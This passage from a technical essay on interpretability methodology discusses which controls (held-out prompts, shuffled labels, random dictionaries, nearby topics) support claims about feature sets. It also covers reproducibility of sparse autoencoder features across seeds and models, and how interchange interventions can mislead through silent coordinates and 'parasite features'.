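Testing on held-out prompts protects against this mistake if the prompts are really new. Comparing with matched random sets doesn't, because nobody chose those sets for their effect on the original prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found their directions on one half of the discharge summaries and reported results on the other half. They also repeated the split with all of a patient's summaries in the same half, since notes about one person share many details. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the score for telling a category's notes from other notes was 0.885 on the half used for selection and 0.877 on the other half (guessing scores 0.5). With thousands of notes, choosing the best directions had inflated the score very little.

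A relativity study will probably have a few hundred questions, so the inflation could be much larger. All versions of a question, including its translations and the version that leaves out the name, should go into the same half. Otherwise, a feature chosen because of a quirk in the question about the ship would be tested on that same quirk.

### A procedure that finds something for any grouping

Testing on held-out prompts can't detect a fault that affects both halves. For instance, a procedure might tend to select features that are active on all clinical text, and adding these might improve classification whatever the categories were. To test for this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues shuffled the category labels across their notes, so that each "category" was an arbitrary group with no shared diagnosis, and reran the whole procedure, including the choice of features. If the resulting directions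 helped the model as much as the real ones, the effect couldn't depend on the diseases.

For relativity, one could mix 200 pairs of questions about relativity with 200 pairs about other physics and label a random half of them "relativity". One would then select features for the pairs with that label and calculate the specific effect on held-out pairs. This effect should be close to zero, because both groups are now about half relativity. If shuffled labels often gave an effect of 1.0, most of the 1.4 in the worked example could come from the procedure.

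Shuffling which half of each pair counts as Einstein's is not a sufficient control, because the expected answer changes along with the label. Patching a feature that separates the two halves would have about the same effect as before, so the procedure would select nearly the same features.

### The word instead of the physics

The prompts about Escher's print separate the theory from its name. In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) ran a similar comparison on Python keywords in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. As in the earlier concept profiles, one group of prompts uses the keyword in its proper role, and the other has the same word elsewhere, such as in a comment. Wilam selected neurons that belonged to the first use and not the second, set them to zero in one layer, and measured how much further the log-probability of the expected token fell on the first group of prompts than on the second. As a control,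 Wilam ablated the same number of random neurons.

| Keyword | Selected neurons | Random neurons | Wilam's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| import | −0.054 | −0.007 | passes |
| try | −0.053 | +0.066 | passes |
| while | −0.051 | +0.042 | passes |
| assert | −0.032 | +0.004 | passes |
| def | −0.018 | −0.009 | marginal |
| for | −0.015 | −0.001 | marginal |
| break | −0.032 | −0.066 | fails |

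Removing the selected neurons had exactly the same effect for "assert" and "break", so only the control, which removed random neurons, distinguishes the two. For "break", removing random neurons had twice the effect of removing the selected ones. Wilam's explanation is that "break" is a rare token for which the model relies on general context, so removing any large group of neurons from that layer hurts the model's prediction of it.

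The four passes are weaker than they look in the table. An effect of −0.054 means the probability falls only about 5% further on one group of prompts than on the other. The results for random neurons run from −0.066 to +0.066, a wider range than for the selected neurons. One would want to see the spread over many random sets for a keyword before trusting its pass. Wilam also ran this test for only one of the two models and one of the two programming languages in the study.

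Wilam calls the test a double dissociation. In neuropsychology, where the term comes from, a double dissociation involves two kinds of damage with opposite effects. One patient can't do the first task but can do the second, and another patient shows the reverse. By that standard, Wilam's test is a single dissociation with a random control, because it never removes the neurons for the bare word. A full version for relativity would ablate two sets, with results like these invented ones:

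| Drop in margin after ablating | Relativity questions without the name | The word without the physics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The set for the theory | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| The set for the word | 0.2 | 1.5 |

In the second row, the questions about Escher's print are disrupted more than those about relativity. The result in the first row therefore can't be explained by the relativity questions being easier to disrupt in general.

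Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the influence of vocabulary by counting how many of the ten features that best identified each category were active. In the Qwen models, a bare diagnosis such as "acute myocardial infarction" activated between 2.0 and 2.7 of the ten on average, while full notes activated all ten. They conclude that the features respond to the patient's situation as the note describes it. But the ten were chosen for being active on full notes, and a three-word diagnosis gives a feature far fewer chances to be active than a long note does. The notes in the classification task also included the section that states the diagnosis. A better test would remove the diagnosis from the notes, as the nameless prompts do for relativity, and check whether the features are still active.

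Vocabulary might also explain the effect through the output, if a set simply promotes the token "slow" or the number of the right option. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked for this by steering with the direction that most directly raises the right letter's probability. This didn't reproduce the effect, and the disease directions were almost at right angles to that direction. A relativity study can make a similar check on the behaviour itself by presenting numbered options in both orders, since a set that promotes "1" will help on half of the questions and hurt on the other half.

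### Nearby topics

A set of units can outperform matched random sets without being specific to the topic. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found this for one kind of circuit. They studied five models on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts, they took the 10% of units with the largest estimated effects, then kept those that appeared for at least half of the prompts. They did this once with whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and once with individual neurons.

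They ablated each circuit on 200 held-out prompts. For the control they call capacity-conserved, they ablated a random set with the same number of units and the same mix of attention heads and MLP blocks. On most tasks, ablating the task's own circuit had a larger effect than ablating the random set. They then ablated the circuits of the other five tasks. Each cell in the table has two figures because they used two methods to estimate effects.

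| | Components | Neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra loss of accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 and 5.4 points | 29.4 and 26.8 points |
| Median share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% and 78.4% | 3.9% and 4.5% |

The component circuits were necessary for most of the tasks but hardly specific to them, largely because the circuits for different tasks consisted of the same MLP blocks. The neuron circuits were specific, but they contained only about 4% of the neurons that mattered most on a typical prompt. Sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B behaved much like neurons. Ablating a task's own features removed 28.3 percentage points more of the original accuracy than ablating another task's features did, compared with 29.7 points for neurons. The same features recurred across prompts only slightly more often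 than the same neurons did.

This is a good reason to look for relativity in features or neurons instead of whole layers. It also suggests that a set chosen by averaging over many questions could be specific and still omit most of what the model uses on any one question.

The neuron circuits were specific to tasks as different as addition and Boolean logic, which is less impressive than specificity between similar tasks would be. The only closely related pair, an easy and a hard set of science questions, was also the only pair whose neuron circuits overlapped substantially. Relativity and Newtonian mechanics are also closely related, so the neighbouring questions should be as close as possible to relativity without depending on it. This dependence can be easy to miss. For example, explaining why gold is yellow involves relativistic effects on its electrons.

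One control for steering is to keep the questions the same and change the edit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues had three models write free-text diagnoses. Steering with the direction for the correct category added 1.1 to 2.3 correct diagnoses per hundred cases, random directions didn't help, and the direction for a wrong category made the diagnoses worse. The last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because anything that promotes a different answer, including a feature for a single word, makes the right one less likely.

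### A dictionary that adds nothing

The remaining rival concerns the dictionary. It offers tens of thousands of directions, and a search for the most effective ones might do just as well if they were random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by training sparse autoencoders with one part held at, or close to, random values. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which contains the feature directions. There were three restricted versions:

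- With a frozen decoder, the directions are random and never change.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction starts out random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- With a frozen encoder, random weights determine what activates each feature, and training adjusts only the thresholds and directions.

Most of the results are for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features. The main comparison is:

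| Measure | Restricted | Fully trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of detection from labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy of identifying a concept from features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The test in the last row matters most for causal claims. Researchers transfer feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The score averages how well the transfer changes the intended fact and how well it leaves the others unchanged.

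For reconstruction and editing, the close match comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which is far from random. A unit-length direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a component of length 0.6 in whatever other direction lowers the training loss. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's activations typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves a lot of room for learning.

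With a fully frozen decoder, the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained version. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail completely on the first part of the score and succeed completely on the second, so the gap is larger than it looks. The learned directions therefore seem to help with editing, but we can't conclude from high scores that they are the model's own units. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, and explicitly not as a verdict against the autoencoders themselves.

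They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of the four kinds of sparse autoencoder explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. Relativity is a rare topic in ordinary text, so a sparse autoencoder could miss its direction. However, the artificial features were independent of one another, unlike features in a real model.

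Later work makes the comparison less clear. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) compares dictionaries by the effects of ablation. A trained dictionary had 2.1 times the effect of an untrained one, but only 1.19 times the effect of a soft-frozen one, and the result changed with how tightly the directions were constrained. Most of the advantage came from the encoder, so learning when features should be active may matter more than learning their exact directions.

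A tie can also mean that the measure is too crude to detect a difference. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the measures in SAEBench, the standard set of tests for these dictionaries. Two were so unreliable that Chanin advises against using them, and the others were noisier than researchers had assumed. Neither of the two is among the four measures that Korznikov and colleagues used, but noise in the others would make a real difference harder to detect.

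Another control randomises the language model instead of the dictionary. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that sparse autoencoders trained on models with random weights often had label and reconstruction scores similar to those for trained models. A model with random weights has learned no physics, so if its dictionary also had a feature with a convincing "relativity" label, the label would reflect patterns in the text, such as a recurring word.

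For the relativity set, the control would be to repeat the whole selection on a dictionary with a frozen decoder. Korznikov and colleagues trained one in about 12 hours on a single GPU. They did not test transcoders, for which the numbers could differ.

### Which controls a claim needs

A minimal claim is that ablating the set makes the model worse at questions about relativity, by more than general damage to the model would explain, and a stronger one is that the set is the model's concept of relativity.

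| Control | Minimal claim | Strong claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out prompts | needed | needed |
| Random sets matched in size, activity and norm | needed | needed |
| The word without the physics, and the physics without the word | not needed | needed |
| Nearby topics | not needed | needed |
| Shuffled labels | needed if the test prompts influenced the selection | needed |
| Random or untrained dictionary | not needed | needed if the set consists of dictionary features |

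The minimal claim can be tested without the nearby topics or the word test, because it remains true even if the set of features represents all of physics or only the name. It is false if the drop disappears on new prompts or if other active features cause the same drop. If researchers have no unused prompts left, they can at least shuffle the labels to measure how large an effect the procedure produces when there is no concept to find.

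Unlike the other controls, the random dictionary tests whether training found the model's own units for relativity. Suppose the best 12 features from a frozen random decoder also had a specific effect of 1.4. We could no longer conclude that training had found those units, because a search through random directions would have found an equally good set. The minimal claim would still hold, because ablating the original set would lower the margin as much as before. A set of the model's own neurons doesn't need this control, because it involves no dictionary.

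## Repeating the result with other dictionaries, prompts and models

All of these controls can use the same dictionary, set of questions and model. Another researcher who changes any of these three may find different features, and what the difference means depends on which one changed.

| What changes | If the result repeats | If it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The prompts | The set doesn't depend on the questions someone happened to write | The set is tied to certain wording, or the model answers different questions in different ways |
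| The selection method | The set isn't a product of one method's errors | One method is wrong, or several sets do the job |
| The random seed of the dictionary | Training tends to find the same units in this model | The units depend partly on the dictionary's starting values |
| The random seed of the model's own training | Models trained this way tend to develop the same mechanism | Training can lead to more than one mechanism |
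| The model family | The mechanism is common to different kinds of model | The claim holds only for the model tested |

Changing the prompts, the selection method or the dictionary does not change the language model, so a different result is evidence against the description of that model. A different result from another model may not be, because a claim about Gemma can still be true if Qwen represents relativity differently.

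### Comparing two sets

Membership overlap between two sets of features is usually measured with the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union, which divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either set. Two sets of 20 that share 8 contain 32 different features, so their index is 8/32 = 0.25. This is well above chance for sets drawn from a pool of 200 active features, where two random sets of 20 would share only about 2, for an index of about 0.05.

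Researchers need to match features from separately trained dictionaries before comparing results, because feature 512 in one dictionary doesn't correspond to feature 512 in the other. They compare the features' directions by cosine similarity and usually count two features as the same if the similarity is at least 0.7.

Functional agreement is whether two sets change the same answers by the same amounts. These invented numbers show how much ablating each of three sets lowers the margin on the five kinds of relativity question:

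| | Clock | Ship's hours | Two ships | Lamps | Heated box | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set 1 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.12 |
| Set 2 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.12 |
| Set 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 1.12 |

The three sets have similar average effects, but set 3 affects different questions from the other two. A correlation across questions would reveal this. Because correlation ignores the size of the effects, one should also report the typical difference between the sets' effects on the same question.

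Two sets of features can have no members in common and still function identically as a whole. Suppose one dictionary represents some content with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another uses (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. The highest cosine similarity between directions from the two dictionaries is 0.67, so no features match and the Jaccard index is 0. But both dictionaries reconstruct the activation (3, 3, 3) exactly, each with its three features at strength 3. Ablating all three features removes the same vector in both cases, but ablating only the first removes (3, 0, 0) with one dictionary and (2, 2, −1) with the other.

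Sets that overlap almost completely can also have very different effects when ablated. For example, two sets of 20 features that share 19 have an index of 19/21, or 0.90. If the feature missing from one set can supply the answer by itself, ablating that set may hardly change the margin, while ablating the other eliminates it.

Researchers can test whether two circuits function alike by running one task's circuit on the other task's prompts. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) does this by keeping one task's connections intact and patching all the others. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), the circuits for naming a country's capital and for naming a capital's country shared only about 40% of their combined connections (a Jaccard index of about 0.4), but each worked well on the other's task.

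### Other prompts

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied how four models distinguish people from things. The models should prefer words such as "officer" after "The victim was examined by the", and words for things or events after "The victim was blinded by the". Punzo and colleagues scored the connections between attention heads and MLPs, and kept the smallest circuit they found with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. They repeated this with three random samples of 500 prompt pairs. In every model, circuits from different samples had a Jaccard index between 0.8 and 1.0.

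The circuits therefore hardly depend on which 500 pairs one uses. But all the pairs followed one template, and the models had answered them correctly by a clear margin. Dropping the final "the" from the prompts, so that a name should follow, changed the circuits more than resampling the pairs did. Circuits found with these new prompts had an index of about 0.4 to 0.7 with the originals, although the original circuits still preferred the right kind of name 69–89% of the time. When Punzo and colleagues changed both the sentences and the kind of answer, the original circuits were right 5–52% of the time, compared with 84–94% for the full models. They conclude that they found a circuit for this behaviour rather than *the* circuit for animacy.

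A relativity study should likewise do more than resample the same questions. A better test would be to have someone else write new questions without seeing the old ones.

New prompts can also show that what looked like one task is several. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that variants of one task can lead to circuits that share few connections and work poorly on each other's prompts. Both results together suggest that the model uses more than one mechanism. If the circuits for the clock questions and the heated-box questions differed in both ways, neither circuit could be the model's knowledge of the whole theory.

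### A guarantee against small changes to the prompts

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to prove that a circuit is stable. Their method works with any selection procedure:

1. Delete each prompt at random with a fixed probability, such as 60%.
2. Select a circuit using the remaining prompts.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component is selected.
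4. Keep the components selected in more than, say, 95% of runs, and leave out the rest.

Suppose someone then adds a prompt to the collection. The random deletion removes it in 60% of runs, so those runs are unaffected. A component that had more than 95% of the votes can lose at most 40 percentage points, so it keeps a majority. With r changes, the deletion removes all of them in a share 0.6^r of runs, so the majority is guaranteed only while 0.95 − (1 − 0.6^r) is at least 0.5. At this deletion rate, that holds for one change but not for two. Anani and colleagues report guarantees for up to 59 changes, which at the same 95% threshold requires deleting 99% of the prompts. With 200 relativity pairs, that would leave about two per run.

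The stated guarantee is that the decision to keep the component will not change, which is more than this argument proves. For example, the procedure might always select a component unless one particular prompt is present. The component wins every vote at first. After someone adds that prompt, it wins only 60% of the votes, which is a majority but less than the 95% required to keep it.

The method still seems useful. On three tasks with GPT-2 Small, the only language model Anani and colleagues tested, certified circuits were as accurate as ordinary ones and had 38–75% fewer connections. But the guarantee covers only changes to the prompts, so it would not apply to a new dictionary or a retrained model. They also overstate the result when they write that certified circuits "provably reflect the concept rather than dataset-specific artifacts". If all 200 questions name Einstein, a feature that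 represents Einstein could win every vote even though it is specific to that dataset.

### Other selection methods

Agreement between two selection methods is better evidence if the methods can fail in different ways. Integrated gradients and the single-gradient estimate both depend on gradients, so when both select the same features, the evidence is weaker than if patching each feature had also confirmed the selection.

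If the methods disagree, they may both be right. In experiments with small networks, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several circuits that each reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and several valid interpretations of the same circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests that this ambiguity persists in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but leaves open whether it also affects circuits made of features.

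*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of neurons in pretrained language models and tested every subset of each group. When the model was unsure of the answer, several different subsets could often each produce it, but this was less common when the model was confident. So if two methods select different relativity sets, a useful check is whether they still disagree on the questions with the largest margins.

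### Other dictionaries for the same model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared pairs of dictionaries trained on the same activations in the same order, with only the random seed changed. They matched features with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each feature in one dictionary with exactly one in the other so that the average cosine similarity is as high as possible. They did this once for the encoders and once for the decoders, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times and a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

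By this rule, two dictionaries of about 32,000 features for Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, and two of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of a typical dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had convincing labels. One, for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, scored 0.865 on a detection test, although the feature it was paired with in the other dictionary had almost nothing in common with it.

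The figures depend on how researchers train the dictionaries. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2. When they compared features by decoder direction alone, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other dictionaries on average. About 52% of features were stable (recurring in at least 95% of the other dictionaries) and about 10% were unstable (recurring in at most 5%). An older training method that penalises total activation made 81% stable at similar sparsity, but its reconstructions were worse. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable when the dictionary allowed 64 active features per token, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256.

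These shares limit how much overlap a relativity study can expect. Suppose 75% of a set of 20 features have matches in a second dictionary. If the second selection contains all 15 matches plus 5 other features, the Jaccard index is 15/25 = 0.60. If only 30% have matches, the highest possible index for a second selection of 20 features is 6/34, or about 0.18. A low index would then reflect the dictionaries more than relativity.

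Gerasimov and colleagues give good evidence that unstable features often don't matter much. Removing unstable features damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many to compensate for the unstable features' lower activity. Labels of unstable features also mentioned word fragments more often (39% compared with 11%). A relativity feature could belong to either group. Those listed on Neuronpedia are active on far fewer tokens than typical stable features, which suggests instability, but their labels describe a subject rather than a word fragment. *Neighbor Crowding* found that activity alone predicts stability poorly, but six statistics from a single dictionary predict it fairly well. Researchers could therefore use such statistics to flag doubtful features in a set before training a second dictionary.

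Unstable features rarely recur individually, but together they cover a similar region of the activation space in every dictionary, as in the example with three directions, so they are not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 features lay in the same two-dimensional plane. The dictionaries found the plane but divided it differently each time. The researchers note that this shows one way instability can arise and may not explain every case.

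Agreement between dictionaries is informative only if their starting values are independent. DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so two of them may agree partly because of their shared start. *Aligned Training* (2026) presents a method that makes dictionaries more consistent across seeds. It attributes an earlier method's apparent success to shared starting values.

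### Other models

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a 51-million-parameter model six times with different seeds. The training text was simple stories, some with a "secret code" that the model had to recall later. All six versions learned to do this. Xu looked for attention heads whose output came to vary with the code, ablated them, and compared the effect with that of ablating random heads in the same layers. This method selected a different group of four to six heads in each version. In one version, it selected four heads, all in the first layer. Ablating them lowered accuracy from 84% to 15%, while ablating four other heads from that layer had no effect. In another version, the four selected heads were all in the last two layers.

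The same recipe therefore gives different results in different versions, but the difference between versions is less clear than it seems. In a figure caption, Xu describes heads from one version as having no effect in another, but a table contradicts this. In the version with late heads, ablating those heads lowered accuracy from 53% to 27%, and ablating the first-layer heads from the other version lowered it to 25%. Xu concludes that both versions use the first-layer heads. But the table has no control with other first-layer heads for that version, so removing any four of them might have done the same damage. If the heads do matter there, the recipe missed half of the circuit.

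The two versions also differed on harder prompts with longer gaps and distracting words, where the version with late heads reached 66% accuracy and the other reached 33%. Two models can therefore give similar answers on the prompts used to study them and still have mechanisms that generalise differently.

Model families can differ in the kind of component a task depends on, as well as in its location. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) studied three models that use about a billion parameters per token. One task was to continue sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to", where the answer is "Anna". The table shows how ablating three kinds of attention head changed accuracy, in percentage points.

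| Heads that attend to | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| the repeated name (Tom) | −33 | −32 | about +1 |
| the right name (Anna) | +7 | −17 | −18 |

The previous-token heads are essential in Pythia, but removing them improves performance in the other two models. In OLMo, the most important heads are those that attend to the repeated name and normally make it a less likely answer. In OLMoE, they are the heads that attend to the correct name. These differences are large, although some of the comparisons with random heads are noisy. In OLMo, the effect of the repeated-name heads appeared infinitely larger than chance with a single random control, but about five times as large as chance with ten.

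Xu also tested three other tasks and reports that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model had the same main component with a comparable effect. Previous-token heads were the main component for three of OLMoE's four tasks, but their effects were not comparable across those tasks.

Individual units recur across models to a small extent. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared 12 models using their responses to 627 sentences. They matched each coordinate of one model's residual stream with the most strongly correlated coordinate of another. On sentences they hadn't used for matching, the correlation averaged 0.27. When they randomly rotated one model's coordinates, which mixes the units but preserves all distances between sentences, the average fell to 0.25. The correlation fell in all 12 comparisons. Choosing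 the best possible rotation instead raised it far above 0.27.

De Varda and colleagues call the coordinates partially canonical because they are neither arbitrary nor the natural units of language. Most of the agreement between models remains when one mixes the units, so two models can have similar representations of relativity even if no unit in one corresponds to a unit in the other. But the study measures correlation in the residual stream, so it can't show whether features selected for their causal effect would also recur.

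### Is a different set a refutation?

According to Paulo and Belrose, many researchers hope that sparse autoencoders will eventually list all the features a model uses. If two dictionaries for the same model share only 30% of their features, they can't both be that list. Paulo and Belrose therefore recommend treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition", one of several ways to divide up the activations.

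This shows that neither decomposition is unique, but it doesn't make either of them false. Both dictionaries in the three-direction example describe the activation exactly. Similarly, if ablating a relativity set lowers the margin by 2.0, finding a second set with the same effect doesn't change that result.

One objection is that this defence would excuse any unstable result. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, and few of those features were stable, so instability can also mean there was little to find. Functional agreement helps to distinguish the two cases. If the second set of features changes the same answers by similar amounts on held-out questions, the original result still holds, though its features are not the only ones that can produce it. Otherwise, the original effect may have been an accident of one dictionary.

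Even when dictionaries show good functional agreement, claims about single features are weaker than claims about the set. In the three-direction example, someone might label the feature (1, 0, 0) "time dilation" when no feature in the other dictionary deserves that label. It would then be wrong to call time dilation one of the model's basic units, even if the three features together carry what the model uses to answer the questions.

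Two sets with the same effects could describe the same content or be separate routes to the answer. Ablating both should distinguish these cases. If the second ablation adds almost nothing, the sets probably describe the same content, and if it lowers the margin much further, the model probably has a second route. The experimenter has to compute the second dictionary's activations after the first edit, or they may subtract the same content twice. Punzo and colleagues ran a similar test. They removed their animacy circuits, repeated the search and found no strong backup.

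The distinction matters for claim D. The first set of features could still be the model's knowledge of relativity if the other features describe the same content in another way, but not if they form a separate route to the same answers. In that case, removing the first set would leave the model with that knowledge.

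## When an intervention succeeds and the interpretation is still wrong

The interpretation can be wrong even if a relativity set passes its test on new prompts and a second dictionary leads to a set with the same effects. An intervention can change the answer through a route that the model doesn't use when nobody intervenes. Repeating the experiment won't reveal this, since the repeated intervention can work through the same route.

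### Comparing the network with a simpler model

We can make an interpretation precise by writing down a small model of how the network supposedly works. For relativity, this model could have three variables: the question, which theory applies, and the answer. The model takes the theory from the prompt and looks up that theory's answer to the question. The claim is then that the selected set plays the role of the "which theory applies" variable.

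This approach is called causal abstraction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes it in two steps. The first translates the network's activations into new variables, for example by rotating the space they lie in. The second groups these variables to match those of the small model. The match holds if intervening on a group has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the small model.

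The usual test is an interchange intervention, which patches values from one prompt into another and compares the output with a prediction. For example, we could patch the set's values from Einstein's half of the question about the ship's hours into Newton's half of the clock question. The small model predicts "slow", because the patch should change only the theory and leave the clock question the same. If the network outputs "8 hours", the set carries the answer to the ship question rather than the theory.

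Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of patches after which the network gives the predicted answer. Suppose a test has 200 patches. In 100 of them the two prompts share a theory, so the answer should stay the same, and in the other 100 the theories differ, so it should change. A patched set with no effect would score 50%. A set that is right in 95 of the first hundred and 75 of the second scores 85%, but the 75% is more informative because it covers only the cases where the patch has to change the answer.

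Geiger and his co-authors discuss a network that learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or both are mismatched. Earlier work looked for groups of neurons that corresponded to "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches", and found none. Rotating the activation space revealed both variables. Distributed alignment search learns such a rotation by adjusting it until patches give the predicted answers, so it optimises the same quantity that researchers later report as evidence.

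### A patch that works through a silent coordinate

In a hypothetical network with one input x, the activation is h = (x, x, 0) and the output is h₁ + h₃. h₂ does not affect the output and h₃ is zero for every input, so the output is always x and comes entirely from h₁.

We now patch from x = −1, where the activation is (−1, −1, 0), into x = 1, where it is (1, 1, 0). Patching along a direction replaces only the part of the activation that lies in that direction.

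| Direction patched | New activation | Output (1 before the patch) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0, 0), which the network uses | (−1, 1, 0) | −1 |
| (0, 1, 0), which it ignores | (1, −1, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1), which is normally silent | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1, 1)/√2, a mixture of the last two | (1, 0, −1) | 0 |

In the last row, the patch changes the activation's component along the mixed direction from 1/√2 to −1/√2, so it subtracts √2 times the direction, or (0, 1, 1). The second coordinate carries the information about x and the third influences the output, but patching either one alone has no effect.

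This mixed patch moves the output only half as far as the correct patch does, but the distance depends on how the second coordinate is scaled. If that coordinate were 2x instead of x, the mixed patch would move the output all the way to −1.

The patch shows that someone can change the output along this direction (claim B), but it doesn't show that the network uses the direction (claim C), and the unpatched network never computes anything through it. Taking the patched values from a real prompt doesn't prevent the problem, because the resulting mixture, (1, 0, −1), is an activation that no input produces. Ablating the mixed direction would also wrongly suggest that the network uses it, because the output falls from 1 to 0.5. Only removing the second and third coordinates completely shows that they don't matter, because the output then stays at 1.

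Lamsiyah and colleagues trace this kind of counterexample to Makelov and colleagues (2024) and give their own version, in which two inputs have the activations (2, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0). The second coordinate is zero for both inputs until a patch mixes it with the third.

### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that the same failure can occur without a silent coordinate. It takes only two ordinary directions, one that separates the prompts into two classes and another that changes the output. A search can learn to read from the first and write to the second, even if the model never connects them. They call the result a parasite feature.

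A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, but a general linear map does not. In the invented network, a map that reads the second coordinate and writes along (0, 1, 1) turns (1, 1, 0) into (1, −1, −2). The output is then −1, the same as if the map had acted on the real cause.

Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map exists if the classes are far enough apart and the prompts within each class are similar enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model adds pairs of numbers. On the first direction, problems that need a carry lie above 5, the rest lie below −5, and problems of the same kind differ by at most 1. On the second direction, all problems lie between −1 and 1, but moving one above 3 would raise the answer by ten, and moving it below −3 would lower it by ten. The map takes the difference between two problems on the first direction and adds half of it on the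 second. This moves a problem by more than 5 when the kinds differ, which always changes the answer, and by at most 0.5 when they are the same, which never does. Every patch therefore gives the predicted result. A similar theorem covers rotations, under stricter conditions.

The first experiment used a deliberately absurd rule: verbs are singular after masculine subjects and plural after feminine ones. Under this rule, "The woman next to the counter" should continue with "are". No competent model of English follows the rule, but the search found directions in several small models along which patching the subject's gender changed the verb's number. In the best layer of Qwen2 1.5B, the patch multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17 with the more flexible map and by about 8 with a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the rotation did slightly better than the flexible map, so using only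 rotations does not reliably prevent such false results.

Nobody would believe that rule, so the parasite misleads no one. The other main example is more worrying because researchers had seriously proposed the interpretation. A benchmark for interpretability methods suggests that a model adding two-digit numbers has an internal variable for carrying a one. If so, patching this variable from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. In Llama 3.1 8B, rotations had not found the variable, but the flexible map found it.

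Sutter and colleagues then used the same method to make the carry change the answer by 1, by 2, and so on up to 9. It worked for every number, with at least 96.6% accuracy. Carrying a one doesn't add 7 to a sum, so the method's success with 10 is no evidence that it found the model's own carry.

They also removed the two-dimensional plane in which the map worked. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% ± 0.13. About 45% of pairs of final digits need a carry, so a model that depended on this plane for carrying should have done far worse. They then moved activations to points all over the plane and recorded how the answers changed. The direction that separated the problems was at right angles to the one that changed the answer. In ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, each prompt's activations already lay in the region that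 produced its own verb form.

The paper's only remedy is to check carefully for parasites. It doesn't recommend giving up flexible maps, because a model may represent some variables in complicated ways. Finding a parasite also doesn't show that the model lacks a variable for the carry, which it may represent elsewhere.

For a relativity set, the risk of misinterpreting a successful patch depends on how someone finds the set. If the patch sets each dictionary feature to its value on the other prompt, it can't link a feature for Einstein's name to a separate feature that promotes "slow", but a patch on a learned combination of features could. Sutter and colleagues also speculate that a sparse autoencoder might merge two unrelated directions into one feature during training, in which case patching whole features wouldn't prevent this problem.

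### Steerable but useless for monitoring

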